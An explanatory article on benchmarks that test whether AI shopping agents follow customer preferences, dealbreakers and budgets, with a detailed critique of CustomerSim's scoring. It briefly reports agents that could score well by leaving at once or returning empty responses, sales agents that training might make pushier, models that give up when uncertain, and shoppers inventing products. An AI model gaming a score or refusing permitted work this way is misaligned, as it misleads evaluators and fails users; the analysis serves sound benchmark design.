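# Do AI Shopping Agents Buy What They Were Told to Buy? Measuring Consistency with Preferences, Dealbreakers and Budgets

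## What a shopping agent is told, and the ways it can go wrong

A shopper agent is a language model (a program that reads and writes text) that decides whether to buy a product. It works from written instructions about what a customer wants, what they refuse and how much they can spend. Some shopper agents make real purchases. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reported that by October 2026 an AI agent could fill a grocery cart and pay for it, with each retailer deciding whether to allow such agents. Other shopper agents play invented customers in simulated purchases, often to test or train other software.

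Researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) to measure whether an agent's purchases fit its instructions. This is a narrower question than whether the agent shops well. For example, a consistent agent won't buy a red bicycle for a customer who has ruled them out, even if the customer has no good reason.

### Buying for someone and playing someone

A *delegate* is a shopper agent that buys for a real user and should follow that user's instructions. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Agentic Commerce World*, a simulated market where AI buyers deal with AI merchants. A shopper wants a grinder for at most $100, and the seller has told its own agent to take no less than $90. Neither agent reveals its limit, and they settle at $95. Because the user's agent both bargains and pays, the $100 limit protects the user only if the agent keeps to it.

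Instructions can also conflict with what the agent already knows about the user. *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark for conversational shopping assistants, requires agents never to break a hard constraint and to put the current session's constraints above long-term preferences. If someone who always buys wool asks for a cotton sweater for a friend, the agent should look for cotton.

A *simulated shopper* plays an invented customer, usually in a chat with a *sales agent*, the model or program that recommends products. *CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, lists sales training, economic simulations, and the testing and training of retail agents as uses. A simulated shopper that buys the wrong laptop undermines the simulation's purpose, even though nobody loses money. Suppose a developer rates a sales agent by how many simulated customers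 buy. If those customers accept laptops they should refuse, a pushy sales agent can score as well as a careful one, and training on that score will favour pushiness. A milder problem occurred in τ²-Bench, a test in which agents serve simulated users. Its descriptions of those users left out details, which according to *CustomerSim* added noise to the results until a later version fixed the descriptions.

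### Preferences and dealbreakers

A *persona* is a written description of a customer's background, preferences, dealbreakers and budget. A *preference* is something the customer would like but can do without. A *dealbreaker*, which many papers call a hard constraint, is a requirement that rules out any product that doesn't meet it. The *budget* is the most the customer will pay, and it works as a numerical dealbreaker. The *acceptable set* is all the products in the catalogue that meet every dealbreaker, including the budget.

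Consumer researchers drew this distinction long before anyone built a shopping agent. *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions* (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009) reviews work on how people narrow down a large choice. Under a conjunctive rule, a product must reach a minimum level on every feature, while a compensatory rule lets strength on one feature make up for weakness on another. Shoppers often use both, screening out most products and then weighing the few that remain. *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules* (Gilbride and Allenby, 2004) models the same two steps statistically. In the model, a product that fails the screen has zero probability of purchase, whatever its other merits. In the paper's study of camera choices, 92% of respondents screened on at least one attribute.

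A screen checks products one at a time and rejects any that fails a single requirement. Weighing compares two or more products, usually by adding up points for each feature. The total reproduces a strict order of priority only if the weights are very unequal. According to Hauser and colleagues, each weight must be double the next one down. If three features are worth 4, 2 and 1 points, a product that lacks the first scores at most 3, which is less than the 4 points for a product that has only the first. With equal weights, a product with two optional extras but no necessary feature outscores one that has only the necessary feature. Several scoring formulas for shopping agents have this weakness.

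Real instructions do not come sorted into preferences and dealbreakers. The same review reprints an email from a study participant in Hong Kong to a friend who was to buy a mobile phone for them. The participant set a budget of about $2,000, ruled out pink phones, and asked for a large screen and a camera of at least 1.0 megapixels. They also said they liked phones that slide or rotate open. They called all of these preferences, but the ban on pink and the megapixel minimum read as dealbreakers, and the sliding design as a preference. The participant also did not much like Lenovo, which could be either. A benchmark can avoid this problem by labelling each requirement in the persona, which makes the purchase easier to grade and the agent's job easier than the friend's. Labelling also holds the agent to a standard that people often miss, since survey respondents readily choose products with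 features they have called unacceptable.

### Four backpacks and five outcomes

Suppose a customer needs a backpack for work and has a budget of $80. A bag that can't hold a 16-inch laptop is a dealbreaker, and a bottle pocket is a preference. The shop sells four bags.

| Bag | Price | Holds a 16-inch laptop | Bottle pocket | In the acceptable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | Yes | No | Yes |
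| B | $75 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | $50 | No | Yes | No |
| D | $95 | Yes | Yes | No |

If the sales agent offers A and C and the shopper buys A, this is a *correct acceptance*. Bag A has no bottle pocket, but the customer doesn't require one.

If the sales agent offers only C and D, the shopper should leave, which is called a *correct rejection*. Bags A and B were in the catalogue, but the sales agent is at fault because it never showed them to the shopper. A delegate that searches the catalogue itself would be at fault for missing them. For a delegate, walking away is clearly right only when the request is *infeasible*, meaning that no product in the catalogue can meet the requirements. This request would be infeasible if the budget were cut to $40. Even then, benchmarks differ on the proper response. Fan and colleagues give credit for a correct decision not to act. In *AcCoRD* (2026),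 a benchmark for agents that shop and book travel with a simulated user, the user has a fallback in mind, such as vanilla protein powder when there is no strawberry. The agent scores points by reporting the problem and settling on the fallback.

Buying C or D is a *wrong acceptance*, because bag C is useless to this customer and D costs $15 too much. The payment system may not catch such a mistake. Fan and colleagues describe a run in which a buyer agent chose a cheaper item with favourable reviews over the item that met a required safety check. The agent had the authority to spend, so the simulated market completed the sale, but the evaluation gave it a score of zero.

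A *wrong rejection* is the opposite error. The sales agent offers A, and the shopper leaves because the bag has no bottle pocket, treating a preference as a dealbreaker. Caution can have a similar effect. Fan and colleagues read through their runs and noticed that some models gave up when uncertain, while Google's Gemini models more often tried another permitted step.

A benchmark has to test for both errors, because an agent can avoid wrong rejections by always buying and wrong acceptances by never buying. If every persona had a suitable product available, the benchmark would mostly fail to penalize an agent that always buys. A single percentage of correct decisions also doesn't show which error an agent tends to make, and the two errors need opposite fixes.

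In the fifth outcome, which falls outside this scheme, the sales agent offers both A and B, and the shopper buys A. The purchase is allowed because A is in the acceptable set, but B has the pocket and also fits the budget. Bag A is $15 cheaper, but nothing in the persona asks for the cheapest bag. A test that only checks whether the purchased bag is in the acceptable set passes this purchase.

Fan and colleagues traced a real error by Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model. The agent's instructions were to spend at most $140, get a warranty of at least 12 months, and put quality first among the products that met both limits. Two products qualified, each with a 24-month warranty. One cost $91 and had a quality score of 82, and the other cost $108 and had a score of 96. The model bought the cheaper one. It received 0.714 out of 1, with full marks for respecting the limits and for its search, and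 lost the remaining 0.286 for not putting quality first. The choice counts as an error only because the instructions ranked quality above price. If a persona lists two preferences without ranking them, and each product satisfies a different one, there may be no best purchase.

### Three ways of grading

With an *answer key*, the makers of a benchmark list the right products before any agent starts, and a program checks whether the purchase is on the list. Pruksachatkun and colleagues grade this way. The method is inexpensive and gives the same verdict every time, but it depends entirely on the list. If someone leaves bag B off by mistake, every agent that buys B loses the point. Du, Li and Zhang (2026) also object in *EComAgentBench* that an exact match cannot show which requirement a failed agent missed. The final result cannot always separate a sound run from a faulty one, either. In one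 part of *Agentic Commerce World*, 99 of the 861 runs that fell short of full marks ended in a state that a fully correct run of the same task had also reached.

A *rubric* splits the request into separate checks. Either plain code can run them, as it did for the 0.714 above, or a *model judge* can, which is a language model that grades another model's behaviour. Du and colleagues use both. Their code sets the expected value of each requirement in advance, such as an average rating of at least 3.5 stars, and the judge only checks the product against that value.

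Other judges have more freedom. *ShopperBench* (Ling, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge to decide questions such as whether a price-conscious shopper consistently avoided overpriced items. Such questions cover the whole search, which a list of acceptable products cannot do. But "overpriced" has no fixed threshold, so the judge must choose one, and Ling and colleagues acknowledge that relying on model judges may introduce bias. The best evidence in favour of judges comes from narrower tasks. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), which tests agents on filling a basket within a budget, the judges agreed with expert-reviewed human verdicts about 97% of the time, though fixed code also did part of the checking. That agreement is good reason to trust judges on well-defined requirements, but much weaker reason to trust their view of what counts as overpriced.

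A *controlled experiment* changes one thing and holds everything else fixed. A researcher could run the backpack request many times, then run it again with a "bestseller" label on bag C. If purchases of C rise by more than chance would explain, the label caused the rise, even though the persona doesn't mention labels. Fan and colleagues use a version of this design to study difficulty, changing one factor, such as the number of items in the cart, while keeping the task and its right answer fixed. This kind of experiment can work without an answer key, which helps when preferences are vague. However, it can miss a mistake the agent makes every time, since an agent that always buys C, with or without the label, would appear perfectly consistent.

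### WebShop

Many later benchmarks build on or react to a simulated store from Princeton. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, filled the store with 1.18 million products from Amazon and paid crowd workers to write 12,087 instructions, each describing a target product. The agent searches, opens pages, picks options such as size or colour, and clicks Buy. A program then computes a reward between 0 and 1 from how well the item matches the instruction:

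> reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The type match lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product, such as butter in place of plant-based meat. The best model in 2022 earned the full reward on 29% of instructions, compared with 59% for human experts.

The formula gives every term equal weight. In the backpack example, laptop fit and the bottle pocket count as two requested attributes, and there are no options. Bag B earns 1, while bags A, C and D each satisfy two of the three terms and earn two thirds. A sound purchase, a bag that cannot hold the laptop and a bag over budget therefore get the same reward, because the formula treats dealbreakers as preferences. The stricter measure, success rate, counts only full rewards, so it treats preferences as dealbreakers and fails bag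 A along with C and D.

WebShop also didn't test whether an agent would decline to buy. The price limit in each instruction was higher than the price of the target product, so a suitable item always existed, and clicking Buy was the only listed action that ended an episode. No sales agent tried to talk the shopper into anything. *AcCoRD* identifies two further gaps. The user states every requirement at the start, which real users seldom do, and the program compares text strings, so it can reject a correct shirt because the instruction asks for "XL" and the listing has "extra-large".

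*AcCoRD* gives no credit for a missed hard requirement and partial credit for a missed soft one, but its main score averages over all the requirements. A protein powder made from milk can therefore earn most of the available points for flavour, size and price, even when the simulated user is lactose intolerant. Only the benchmark's stricter measure, under which a purchase must meet every requirement, counts that powder as a failure.

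## CustomerSim: a benchmark with a list of acceptable products for each persona

CustomerSim's answer key lists the acceptable products for each of 360 personas. A program compares the simulated shopper's final decision with that list.

The design grew out of an earlier Salesforce project. In *Salespeople vs SalesBot*, Murakhovs'ka, Laban and colleagues (2023) used a language model to generate ten sets of shopping preferences for each of six product categories. They marked by hand which products suited each set, and found about four acceptable ones in a catalogue of 30. They used these lists to grade the seller. Their sales agent made correct recommendations 44% of the time, compared with 54% for professional salespeople. A conversation ended only when the simulated shopper accepted a recommendation, so the shopper could have prevented some of these failures by holding out for a suitable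 product. Some of the professionals persuaded it to exceed its budget. Pruksachatkun and colleagues kept the two-agent design but used the lists to grade the shopper.

### The catalogue and the customers

The catalogue has 468 products in five categories: women's clothing, men's clothing, laptops, smartwatches and games. Pruksachatkun and colleagues started from real product data, including Amazon listings. They cleaned up the features by hand, using information from manufacturers and retailers, and added photographs. They then used ChatGPT to rewrite the descriptions in a consistent style. They also added details that could show whether a product violates a dealbreaker, such as the properties of a fabric. This makes the answer key easier to defend, but it also makes the catalogue more complete than a real shop's, where a listing may leave out a fact the customer needs.

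The personas' backgrounds come from NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025), a collection of six million invented Americans whose characteristics follow census and labour statistics. Pruksachatkun and colleagues took each persona's age and background and added shopping requirements. For each product category, they listed attributes such as product type, material and functional features. They sampled some of these as the persona's preferences and others as its dealbreakers, aiming for varied but sensible combinations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, helped polish the wording without changing the underlying requirements.

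Pruksachatkun and colleagues write that starting from Nemotron "prevents distributional biases", which is too strong. A few hundred personas are a small sample of six million, and census data doesn't show how many 82-year-olds refuse to buy jeans that need dry cleaning. The requirements come from the researchers' own sampling. They are more careful when discussing limitations, where they warn against using the personas to draw broad conclusions about consumers.

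Some personas are infeasible by design, so that the benchmark also tests whether a shopper will leave without buying. In one conversation from an earlier version, which included cars, a customer called Mary wants an SUV for less than $15,000, but the cheapest one the sales agent can find costs $40,445. Mary correctly leaves. The paper does not report how many personas are infeasible, so readers can't judge how much credit a shopper could earn by refusing everything.

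Crystal is an ordinary persona from the women's clothing category:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Age | 82 |
| Looking for | Jeans |
| Budget | $50 |
| Background | Volunteers at the library and runs errands, so needs practical and comfortable jeans |
| Preferences | Slim fit; durable fabric such as cotton or denim |
| Dealbreakers | Under $50; machine-washable |
| Acceptable products | Four pairs: the Low-Rise Flare Jean, the Stovepipe Mid-Rise Jean, a mid-rise boot jean and a baggy low-rise boyfriend jean |

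The list correctly includes a baggy pair, because Crystal's slim fit is only a preference. The price limit is slightly ambiguous, since a pair costing exactly $50 is within the budget but not "under $50". The washing requirement can also be hard to check if a listing names the fabric without giving care instructions.

This kind of answer key takes a lot of work to build. If the 468 products were spread evenly over the five categories, each persona would have about 94 candidates, and the benchmark would have roughly 34,000 pairs of persona and product. Most pairs are easy to judge, such as a skirt for a persona who wants jeans. But a 1% error rate would still mean about 340 wrong labels, including some on products that the sales agent often recommends.

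### How a conversation runs

The same sales agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, serves every shopper. It first greets the customer and asks what they are looking for. It has two search tools, one for a buying guide with general advice and one for products, and can search repeatedly during the conversation. Each search returns the four entries closest in meaning to the query, and product results include pictures.

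A search by meaning does not enforce a price limit. If the sales agent searches for "jeans under $50", a $68 pair with a similar description may be among the four results, and an acceptable pair may be missing. The sales agent then has to notice the price, and the shopper has to refuse the $68 pair.

The shopper has no search tool and learns about the stock only from the sales agent. Its prompt contains the persona, the preferences and the dealbreakers. It also includes the rule that the shopper is willing to accept a product that meets its dealbreakers but not its preferences, although it would rather have both. The open models also get worked examples. In one, a customer who has a $100 limit and would like a smartwatch with GPS rejects a $120 watch and buys a $90 watch without GPS. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can apply a rule it has been given, not whether it would work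 out the difference between a preference and a dealbreaker by itself.

The shopper ends the conversation either with "add to cart", which buys the product it names, or with "end conversation", which leaves without buying. Between the greeting and the final command, it can ask questions, turn down a product or wait for something better, and none of this directly affects the score.

### The decision alignment formula

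Decision alignment gives each conversation a score of 1 or 0. With "none" standing for no purchase, the formula is:

> DA(C) = 1 if a(C) ≠ none, a(C) ∈ R(C) and a(C) ∈ A
>
> DA(C) = 1 if a(C) = none and R(C) ∩ A = ∅
>
> DA(C) = 0 otherwise

- **C** is the whole conversation.
- **R(C)** is the set of products that the sales agent recommends during the conversation.
- **a(C)** is the shopper's final action, either the product it buys or "none".
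- **A** is the persona's acceptable set, which for Crystal is the four pairs of jeans.

The symbol ∈ means "is a member of", ∩ gives the members that two sets share, and ∅ is the empty set. The first line therefore covers a shopper that buys a recommended, acceptable product. The second covers a shopper that buys nothing when the sales agent has recommended no acceptable product. The benchmark's main metric is the share of conversations that score 1.

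To see the formula at work, suppose the shop also sells a $68 pair of jeans, which Crystal should refuse. Here are six ways the conversation could go:

| | The sales agent recommends | Crystal's shopper | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Low-Rise Flare Jean and the $68 pair | Buys the Low-Rise Flare Jean | 1 |
| 2 | The Low-Rise Flare Jean and the $68 pair | Buys the $68 pair | 0 |
| 3 | The Low-Rise Flare Jean and the $68 pair | Leaves | 0 |
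| 4 | Only the $68 pair | Leaves | 1 |
| 5 | Nothing yet | Leaves | 1 |
| 6 | Only the $68 pair | Buys the Stovepipe Mid-Rise Jean | 0 |

The first four scores are what one would want for a correct acceptance, a wrong acceptance, a wrong rejection and a correct rejection.

A score of 0 is reasonable for the simulated shopper in conversation 6, even though the jeans meet both of Crystal's dealbreakers, because it could only have guessed that the shop stocked them. Shopper agents do make up purchases. In one of the paper's transcripts, a shopper running on the open model GLM-4.6V tries to buy an Apple Watch Series 8 in its first message, before the sales agent has shown it anything. In another, it tries to buy a "Basic Laptop for Freelance Writing", which isn't a product. But a delegate that found the jeans in conversation 6 by searching the catalogue for a real customer would deserve full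 credit.

In the formula, "none" covers failed purchases as well as decisions to leave. A shopper that says in the chat that it is buying an acceptable product but formats the command incorrectly has bought nothing, so it fails. About a quarter of GLM-4.6V's conversations contained a badly formatted command, so a low score for a model like this may partly reflect trouble with the software rather than a failure to follow the persona.

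### A perfect score for leaving at once

Conversation 5 shows a serious flaw in the scoring. The shopper leaves before the sales agent recommends anything, so R(C) is empty and has nothing in common with the acceptable set. The second line of the formula then gives a score of 1. The same would happen for every persona, including those with suitable products in the catalogue, so a program that always ended the conversation in its first turn would score 100%.

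Pruksachatkun and colleagues consider leaving in the first turn an error and report how often it happens in a separate column, but the formula contains no exception for it. The column also doesn't count a shopper that answers one question and leaves in its second turn, before seeing a product.

The problem makes at least one of the published results hard to interpret. The open model Qwen3 left in the first turn in 27% of its conversations overall and in 41% of those about games. Its decision alignment on games was 46%. Suppose it had 100 conversations about games. If the scoring program followed the formula literally, 41 of the model's 46 successes came from leaving at once, and it made the right decision in only 5 of the 59 conversations it stayed in, or about 8%. If the program gave no credit for leaving at once, the model was right in 46 of those 59 conversations, or 78%.

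The simplest fix is to give the shopper credit for leaving only after the sales agent has recommended at least one product or reported that it has nothing suitable. The second condition is necessary because an honest sales agent may recommend nothing when the request is infeasible, and the shopper should still get credit for leaving in that case.

### Why the benchmark needs an "always leave" baseline

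Even with that repair, a shopper could do well without reading its persona. It could wait for the sales agent's recommendation and then leave without buying every time. It would be right for every infeasible persona, and whenever the sales agent failed to find an acceptable product.

τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, has already had this problem. Some requests in its airline section are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a trivial agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the tasks, more than the 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o, because the correct outcome for an impossible request is an unchanged booking. Zhu and colleagues argue that an agent should be able to pass a task only if it has the ability the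 task is meant to test, but the trivial agent couldn't look up a booking or interpret a ticket's rules.

The CustomerSim paper reports no "always leave" baseline, so a middling score is hard to interpret. A model's score of 48% would show very little ability to follow its persona if a shopper that always listens and leaves would get 40%, but much more if that shopper would get 10%. A second baseline that always buys the first recommended product would show what a shopper could score by trusting the sales agent.

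### One score for two opposite errors

The headline figure also hides which mistakes a shopper makes. Let *p* be the share of conversations in which the sales agent recommends at least one acceptable product. Let *s* be the share of those conversations in which the shopper buys an acceptable product, and let *r* be the share of the remaining conversations in which it leaves. Then:

> decision alignment = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

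Suppose *p* is 60%. One shopper buys something in every conversation. It picks an acceptable product whenever there is one and an unsuitable product otherwise, so its *s* is 100%, its *r* is 0% and its score is 60%. Another shopper never buys anything unsuitable, but buys an acceptable product in only a third of the conversations where there is one. Its score is 60% × ⅓ + 40% × 100%, which is also 60%.

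The first shopper would make a pushy sales agent look better than it is, and the second would make a good one look useless. The paper describes examples of both errors but doesn't report how much each affects the scores. Publishing *p*, *s* and *r* for each model would show this, and calculating decision alignment already requires the same information. The formula also gives the score for the "always leave" baseline. A shopper that hears the same recommendations and always leaves has an *s* of 0% and an *r* of 100%, so its score is 1 − *p*.

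### The sales agent's part in the score

Using one sales agent for every shopper makes the comparison fairer, but the shoppers still don't all see the same products. A shopper that immediately asks for machine-washable jeans under $50 makes the agent's search easy, while one that only asks for something comfortable may see four pairs that are too expensive. If the second shopper leaves, it scores 1, even though its own vague request caused the poor recommendations. Because the two shoppers choose from different products, *p* differs between them. Changing the sales agent would change *p* again, so a CustomerSim score depends on both the shopper and the sales agent.

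It can also be unclear what counts as a recommendation. In one transcript, a shopper wants a rugged smartwatch for hiking. The sales agent goes through four watches and says it wouldn't recommend any of them. The shopper asks for the closest option and buys the $215 Pebble that the agent suggests. Before that suggestion, R(C) could have contained four watches or none, depending on whether it includes products the agent advises against. This matters if the agent wrongly dismisses an acceptable product and the shopper then leaves. Leaving would be a wrong rejection if R(C) includes every product mentioned, but a correct one if it includes only those the agent endorsed.

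To avoid both problems, a researcher could add a second test in which every shopper sees the same fixed set of products and makes one decision. This would measure how well a model applies its dealbreakers, without the effects of the conversation. The full conversation would still be needed to test whether the model asks useful questions and resists a persuasive sales agent.

### Acceptable products and ideal ones

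The paper defines the set A as acceptable products "including ideal" ones, and the formula scores them all the same, so buying the less suitable of two acceptable products, as with backpacks A and B, doesn't lower the score. A shopper could ignore its preferences completely without losing a point, even though it is prompted to favour products that meet them.

This is a defensible pass mark, because the alternative is to fail purchases that the customer would accept. High decision alignment would be evidence that a model respects dealbreakers, but almost no evidence of whether it buys what the customer would like best. Pruksachatkun and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe shoppers as too lenient for accepting products that violate "explicit preferences or dealbreakers", even though their formula counts only the dealbreakers.

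A second score could cover the preferences. It would measure how often a better acceptable product was on offer when the shopper bought an acceptable one. Crystal's entry has only one list, so the researchers would first have to mark which of the four pairs are ideal and decide how to rank a slim pair in a less durable fabric against a baggy pair in denim.

### From SalesSim to CustomerSim

The benchmark first appeared in May 2026 as SalesSim. The researchers later changed its name, personas and catalogue. CustomerSim is the newest version as of early December 2026.

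| | SalesSim | CustomerSim |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 274 | 468 |
| Personas | 674 | 360 |
| Women's clothing | 73 | 73 |
| Men's clothing | 77 | 77 |
| Smartwatches | 83 | 83 |
| Games | 147 | 100 |
| Laptops | None | 27 |
| Rings | 147 | None |
| Cars | 147 | None |

Rings and cars accounted for 294 of SalesSim's 674 personas, or 44%. Dropping them can change a model's overall score even if the model stays the same. For example, a model that makes the right decision 90% of the time with rings and cars and 60% of the time with everything else would score 73% on SalesSim and 60% on CustomerSim, counting each persona once. A reader comparing the two scores could wrongly conclude that the model had got much worse.

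Comparing results from different versions within a single category is safer, but still unreliable. The number of clothing and smartwatch personas stayed the same, but the whole catalogue grew by 194 products. New products can push an acceptable one out of the four search results, add acceptable products where there were few, or make an infeasible request feasible. Any of these changes would alter which decisions count as correct, so to compare an older model fairly with a newer one, researchers need to run both on the same version.

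The old name can also cause confusion. Salesforce AI Research's *SalesSim* is a software package that simulates laptop sales, with eight graders that assess how realistic an AI customer is. Its description mentions neither decision alignment nor the lists of acceptable products. A score "on SalesSim" could therefore be a measure of realism that has little to do with whether the shopper bought the right product.

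## Fabric and other facts the agent must infer

A shopper agent can check some dealbreakers by reading the listing, such as a requirement that jeans cost less than $50. Other dealbreakers depend on facts that the listing leaves out. Suppose a persona has sensitive skin and refuses any fabric that might irritate it, and the shop offers a sweater of 80% wool and 20% nylon. The listing doesn't mention irritation, so the agent has to know that many people with sensitive skin find wool itchy. This is harder than recognizing that "XL" and "extra-large" mean the same size, because wool only makes itching more likely, and a very soft wool might be fine.

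SalesSim, the earlier version of CustomerSim, includes problems like this on purpose. Pruksachatkun and colleagues meant the fabric details in its clothing listings to require common sense, and they give sensitive skin as an example. They also wrote fabric requirements into some personas. To make the task more manageable, they put rules about materials in the shopper's prompt, so the task depends less on the model's existing knowledge of textiles.

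### The rules for men's clothing

| Property | Materials that usually have it | Materials that usually lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Moisture-wicking or quick-drying | Polyester, nylon, spandex, bamboo | Cotton, denim |
| Breathable | Anything containing cotton or bamboo | Fully synthetic fabrics (less breathable) |
| Water-resistant | Polyurethane (PU), faux leather, nylon | Cotton, denim |
| Flexible | Clothes in a relaxed style | No rule |

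The shopper is also told not to infer water resistance, seamless construction or reinforced stitching unless the listing states them, and not to "hallucinate" that a product is moisture-wicking.

The instruction on water resistance conflicts with the rule about nylon. If a customer needs a water-resistant jacket and the listing mentions only a nylon shell, the agent should buy it according to the rule but refuse it according to the instruction. One way to reconcile them is to say that a fabric can rule out water resistance, as cotton does, but never prove it. But then there was no reason to name nylon, PU and faux leather as water-resistant. An agent could follow a reasonable reading of the prompt and still lose the point, because the answer key can accept only one of the two decisions.

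The rules also don't cover blends. A fabric of 80% cotton and 20% polyester contains one fibre from each side of the moisture-wicking row, and the prompt sets no threshold for deciding which side applies.

### The sweatpants

In one of the paper's transcripts, a shopper asks for sweatpants under $300. Its must-haves include a breathable, moisture-wicking fabric, which draws sweat away from the skin. The sales agent finds four pairs and warns that "none of these are explicitly labeled moisture-wicking". It ranks the $59 Standard Cloth Pintuck Sweatpant first. The fabric is 68% viscose, 27% nylon and 5% spandex, and the sales agent says the nylon and spandex suggest it will dry faster than pure cotton. The shopper immediately buys the pair without asking any questions.

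Pruksachatkun and colleagues call this a failure and say the shopper ignored the knowledge in its prompt. But the rules link nylon and spandex with moisture-wicking, and those two fibres make up 32% of the fabric. The other 68% is viscose, which the rules don't mention. Breathability is just as unclear. The fabric contains no cotton or bamboo, but viscose is made from plant cellulose, so it is not fully synthetic either.

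The mention of bamboo makes the case harder still. According to the FTC, the US agency that enforces textile labelling, viscose is the same thing as rayon, and manufacturers can make it from bamboo. Sellers may call such a fabric "viscose made from bamboo" but not simply "bamboo". A shopper that knows this could reasonably apply the bamboo rule to viscose, and would then expect the sweatpants to be both breathable and moisture-wicking. At least four readings of the prompt are possible:

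| How the shopper interprets the blend | Moisture-wicking? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Some nylon or spandex is enough | Yes | Buy |
| The main fibre decides, and viscose is like bamboo | Yes | Buy |
| The main fibre decides, and viscose is like cotton | No | Refuse |
| Only a statement in the listing counts | Unknown | Refuse |

Textile research gives some support to treating viscose like cotton. *Thermal and Moisture Management Properties of Knitted Fabrics for Skin-Contact Workwear* (Vasile, Vega Arellano and colleagues, 2025) cites standard figures for moisture regain, the amount of water a fibre takes up from the air as a share of its dry weight: 11% for viscose, 8.5% for cotton and 0.4% for polyester. *Fiber types and fabric structures influence on weft knitted fabrics* (Hoque, Hossain and colleagues, 2022) measured how far water climbed up strips of fabric in 30 minutes. In a plain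 jersey knit, water climbed about as far in viscose as in cotton, and farther in polyester.

Vasile and colleagues also tested the fabrics of 18 work shirts. The fabric closest to that of the sweatpants was 56% modal (a relative of viscose) and 40% nylon, with a little carbon fibre and spandex. They classed it as slow-absorbing and slow-drying, which suggests that the sweatpants might not suit this customer. But it was also the heaviest of the 18 and let the least air through, so the tight knit may explain the result just as well as the fibres do.

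The same tests show that fibre content is a poor guide to how a shirt handles moisture. Two of the shirts were both 45% cotton and 55% polyester, but on a moisture management index from 0 to 1, one scored below 0.2 and the other at least 0.7. Hoque and colleagues likewise found that viscose wicked less than cotton in two denser knits but equally well in plain jersey. The rules treat "moisture-wicking or quick-drying" as one property, but a shirt can wick well and still dry slowly. A 95% cotton shirt in the Vasile study carried liquid quickly to its outer side but took about 25 minutes to dry, longer than almost all the others.

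The purchase was probably a mistake because the shopper bought the sweatpants before anyone had established that they met a dealbreaker, even though the sales agent had just pointed out the gap. This reason differs from the one in the paper, as there was no clear rule about viscose for the shopper to break.

A customer at the real shop would have the same problem. Urban Outfitters' *Standard Cloth Pintuck Sweatpant* page gives the same three percentages and does not mention moisture-wicking or breathability. Some shops do provide this information, such as REI, whose *Vuori Fleet Pants* page lists moisture-wicking as "Yes" alongside the fibre percentages. With a line like that in the catalogue, the shopper could check the dealbreaker without needing to know the properties of nylon.

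### The dress

In another transcript, Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, shops for a dress for formal work events and dinner parties. The sales agent recommends a $15.99 sheath dress and includes the care instructions, "machine wash cold", in its first description. The shopper then asks what the dress is made of, because it wants a fabric that will keep its shape and allow easy movement. The sales agent can't tell it. According to the catalogue, the material may vary by colour and pattern. The shopper buys the dress anyway and gives machine-washability as one of its reasons.

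Pruksachatkun and colleagues count this as a failure on the grounds that the catalogue confirmed neither the fibre content nor the care instructions, so the shopper had accepted a dealbreaker that "was never actually confirmed". They are right about the fibre content but wrong about the care instructions, which the sales agent had given in its first recommendation. Its later warning concerned only the materials. The sales agent gave a single care instruction for the whole product and never withdrew it, so the shopper had good reason to believe that the dress was machine-washable, even though a different material might need different care.

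The shopper's reasoning about the fabric was much weaker. The sales agent suggested that the pleated waist, concealed zip and back slit pointed to a comfortable dress, and the shopper concluded from these details that it would hold its shape. A back slit makes walking easier, but a concealed zip is no evidence that a fabric will survive frequent wear. The sales agent had also asked which colour the shopper was considering and offered to assess the material once it had the composition, but the shopper never answered. The purchase was premature if keeping its shape was a dealbreaker for this persona, though the dress could still be acceptable if that was only a preference.

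The decision alignment formula doesn't use these explanations, so a mistaken one doesn't prove that the score was wrong. But if whoever compiled the list also overlooked the care instructions, the benchmark would count it as an error to accept a dress that met the washing requirement. The researchers chose both transcripts to illustrate failures, and neither explanation fully fits its conversation, so less obvious cases elsewhere in the answer key deserve a careful check.

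### Three errors behind the same bad purchase

A shopping agent that buys an unsuitable fabric may lack the relevant fact about materials. For example, it may have learned incorrectly that cotton wicks sweat well. Better training or a rule in the prompt could correct this.

Alternatively, the shopper may have the fact but fail to apply it. It might correctly judge that cotton is a poor choice for someone who needs a moisture-wicking fabric, then buy cotton sweatpants because the sales agent praised their pockets. This shopper needs to give the dealbreaker more weight, and more information about cotton wouldn't help.

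The agent may also treat missing information as a yes. The dress shopper asked the right question about the fabric, got no answer and carried on as if the answer had been favourable. An agent in this position should keep asking or leave without buying.

All three errors produce a decision alignment score of 0 if the product is outside the acceptable set. The shopper gave no reasons for buying the sweatpants, so any of the three could have caused the purchase. Pruksachatkun and colleagues attributed it to ignored knowledge, but the transcript is more consistent with missing information.

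### Testing each error separately

A researcher can test what a model knows about materials by asking it questions, without a purchase. *ECKGBench* (2025) tests models on product facts this way, including what a product does, whom it suits and which season it is for. It also covers subtler relations, such as whether two styles are similar. A fabric version could ask whether viscose usually wicks moisture and accept "it depends on the knit" as a correct answer.

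Knowing each property separately may not be enough to choose a fabric. *MLLM-Fabric* (2025), a study of a robot system that sorts and selects fabrics, gave models tasks such as finding a soft lining for a formal suit. The system's own model failed twice, both times when comparing fabrics on three properties, and comparisons on two properties were easier for it. This is a reason to test combinations like "breathable, moisture-wicking and durable" as well as single facts, although two failures are very little evidence and models have improved a lot since 2025.

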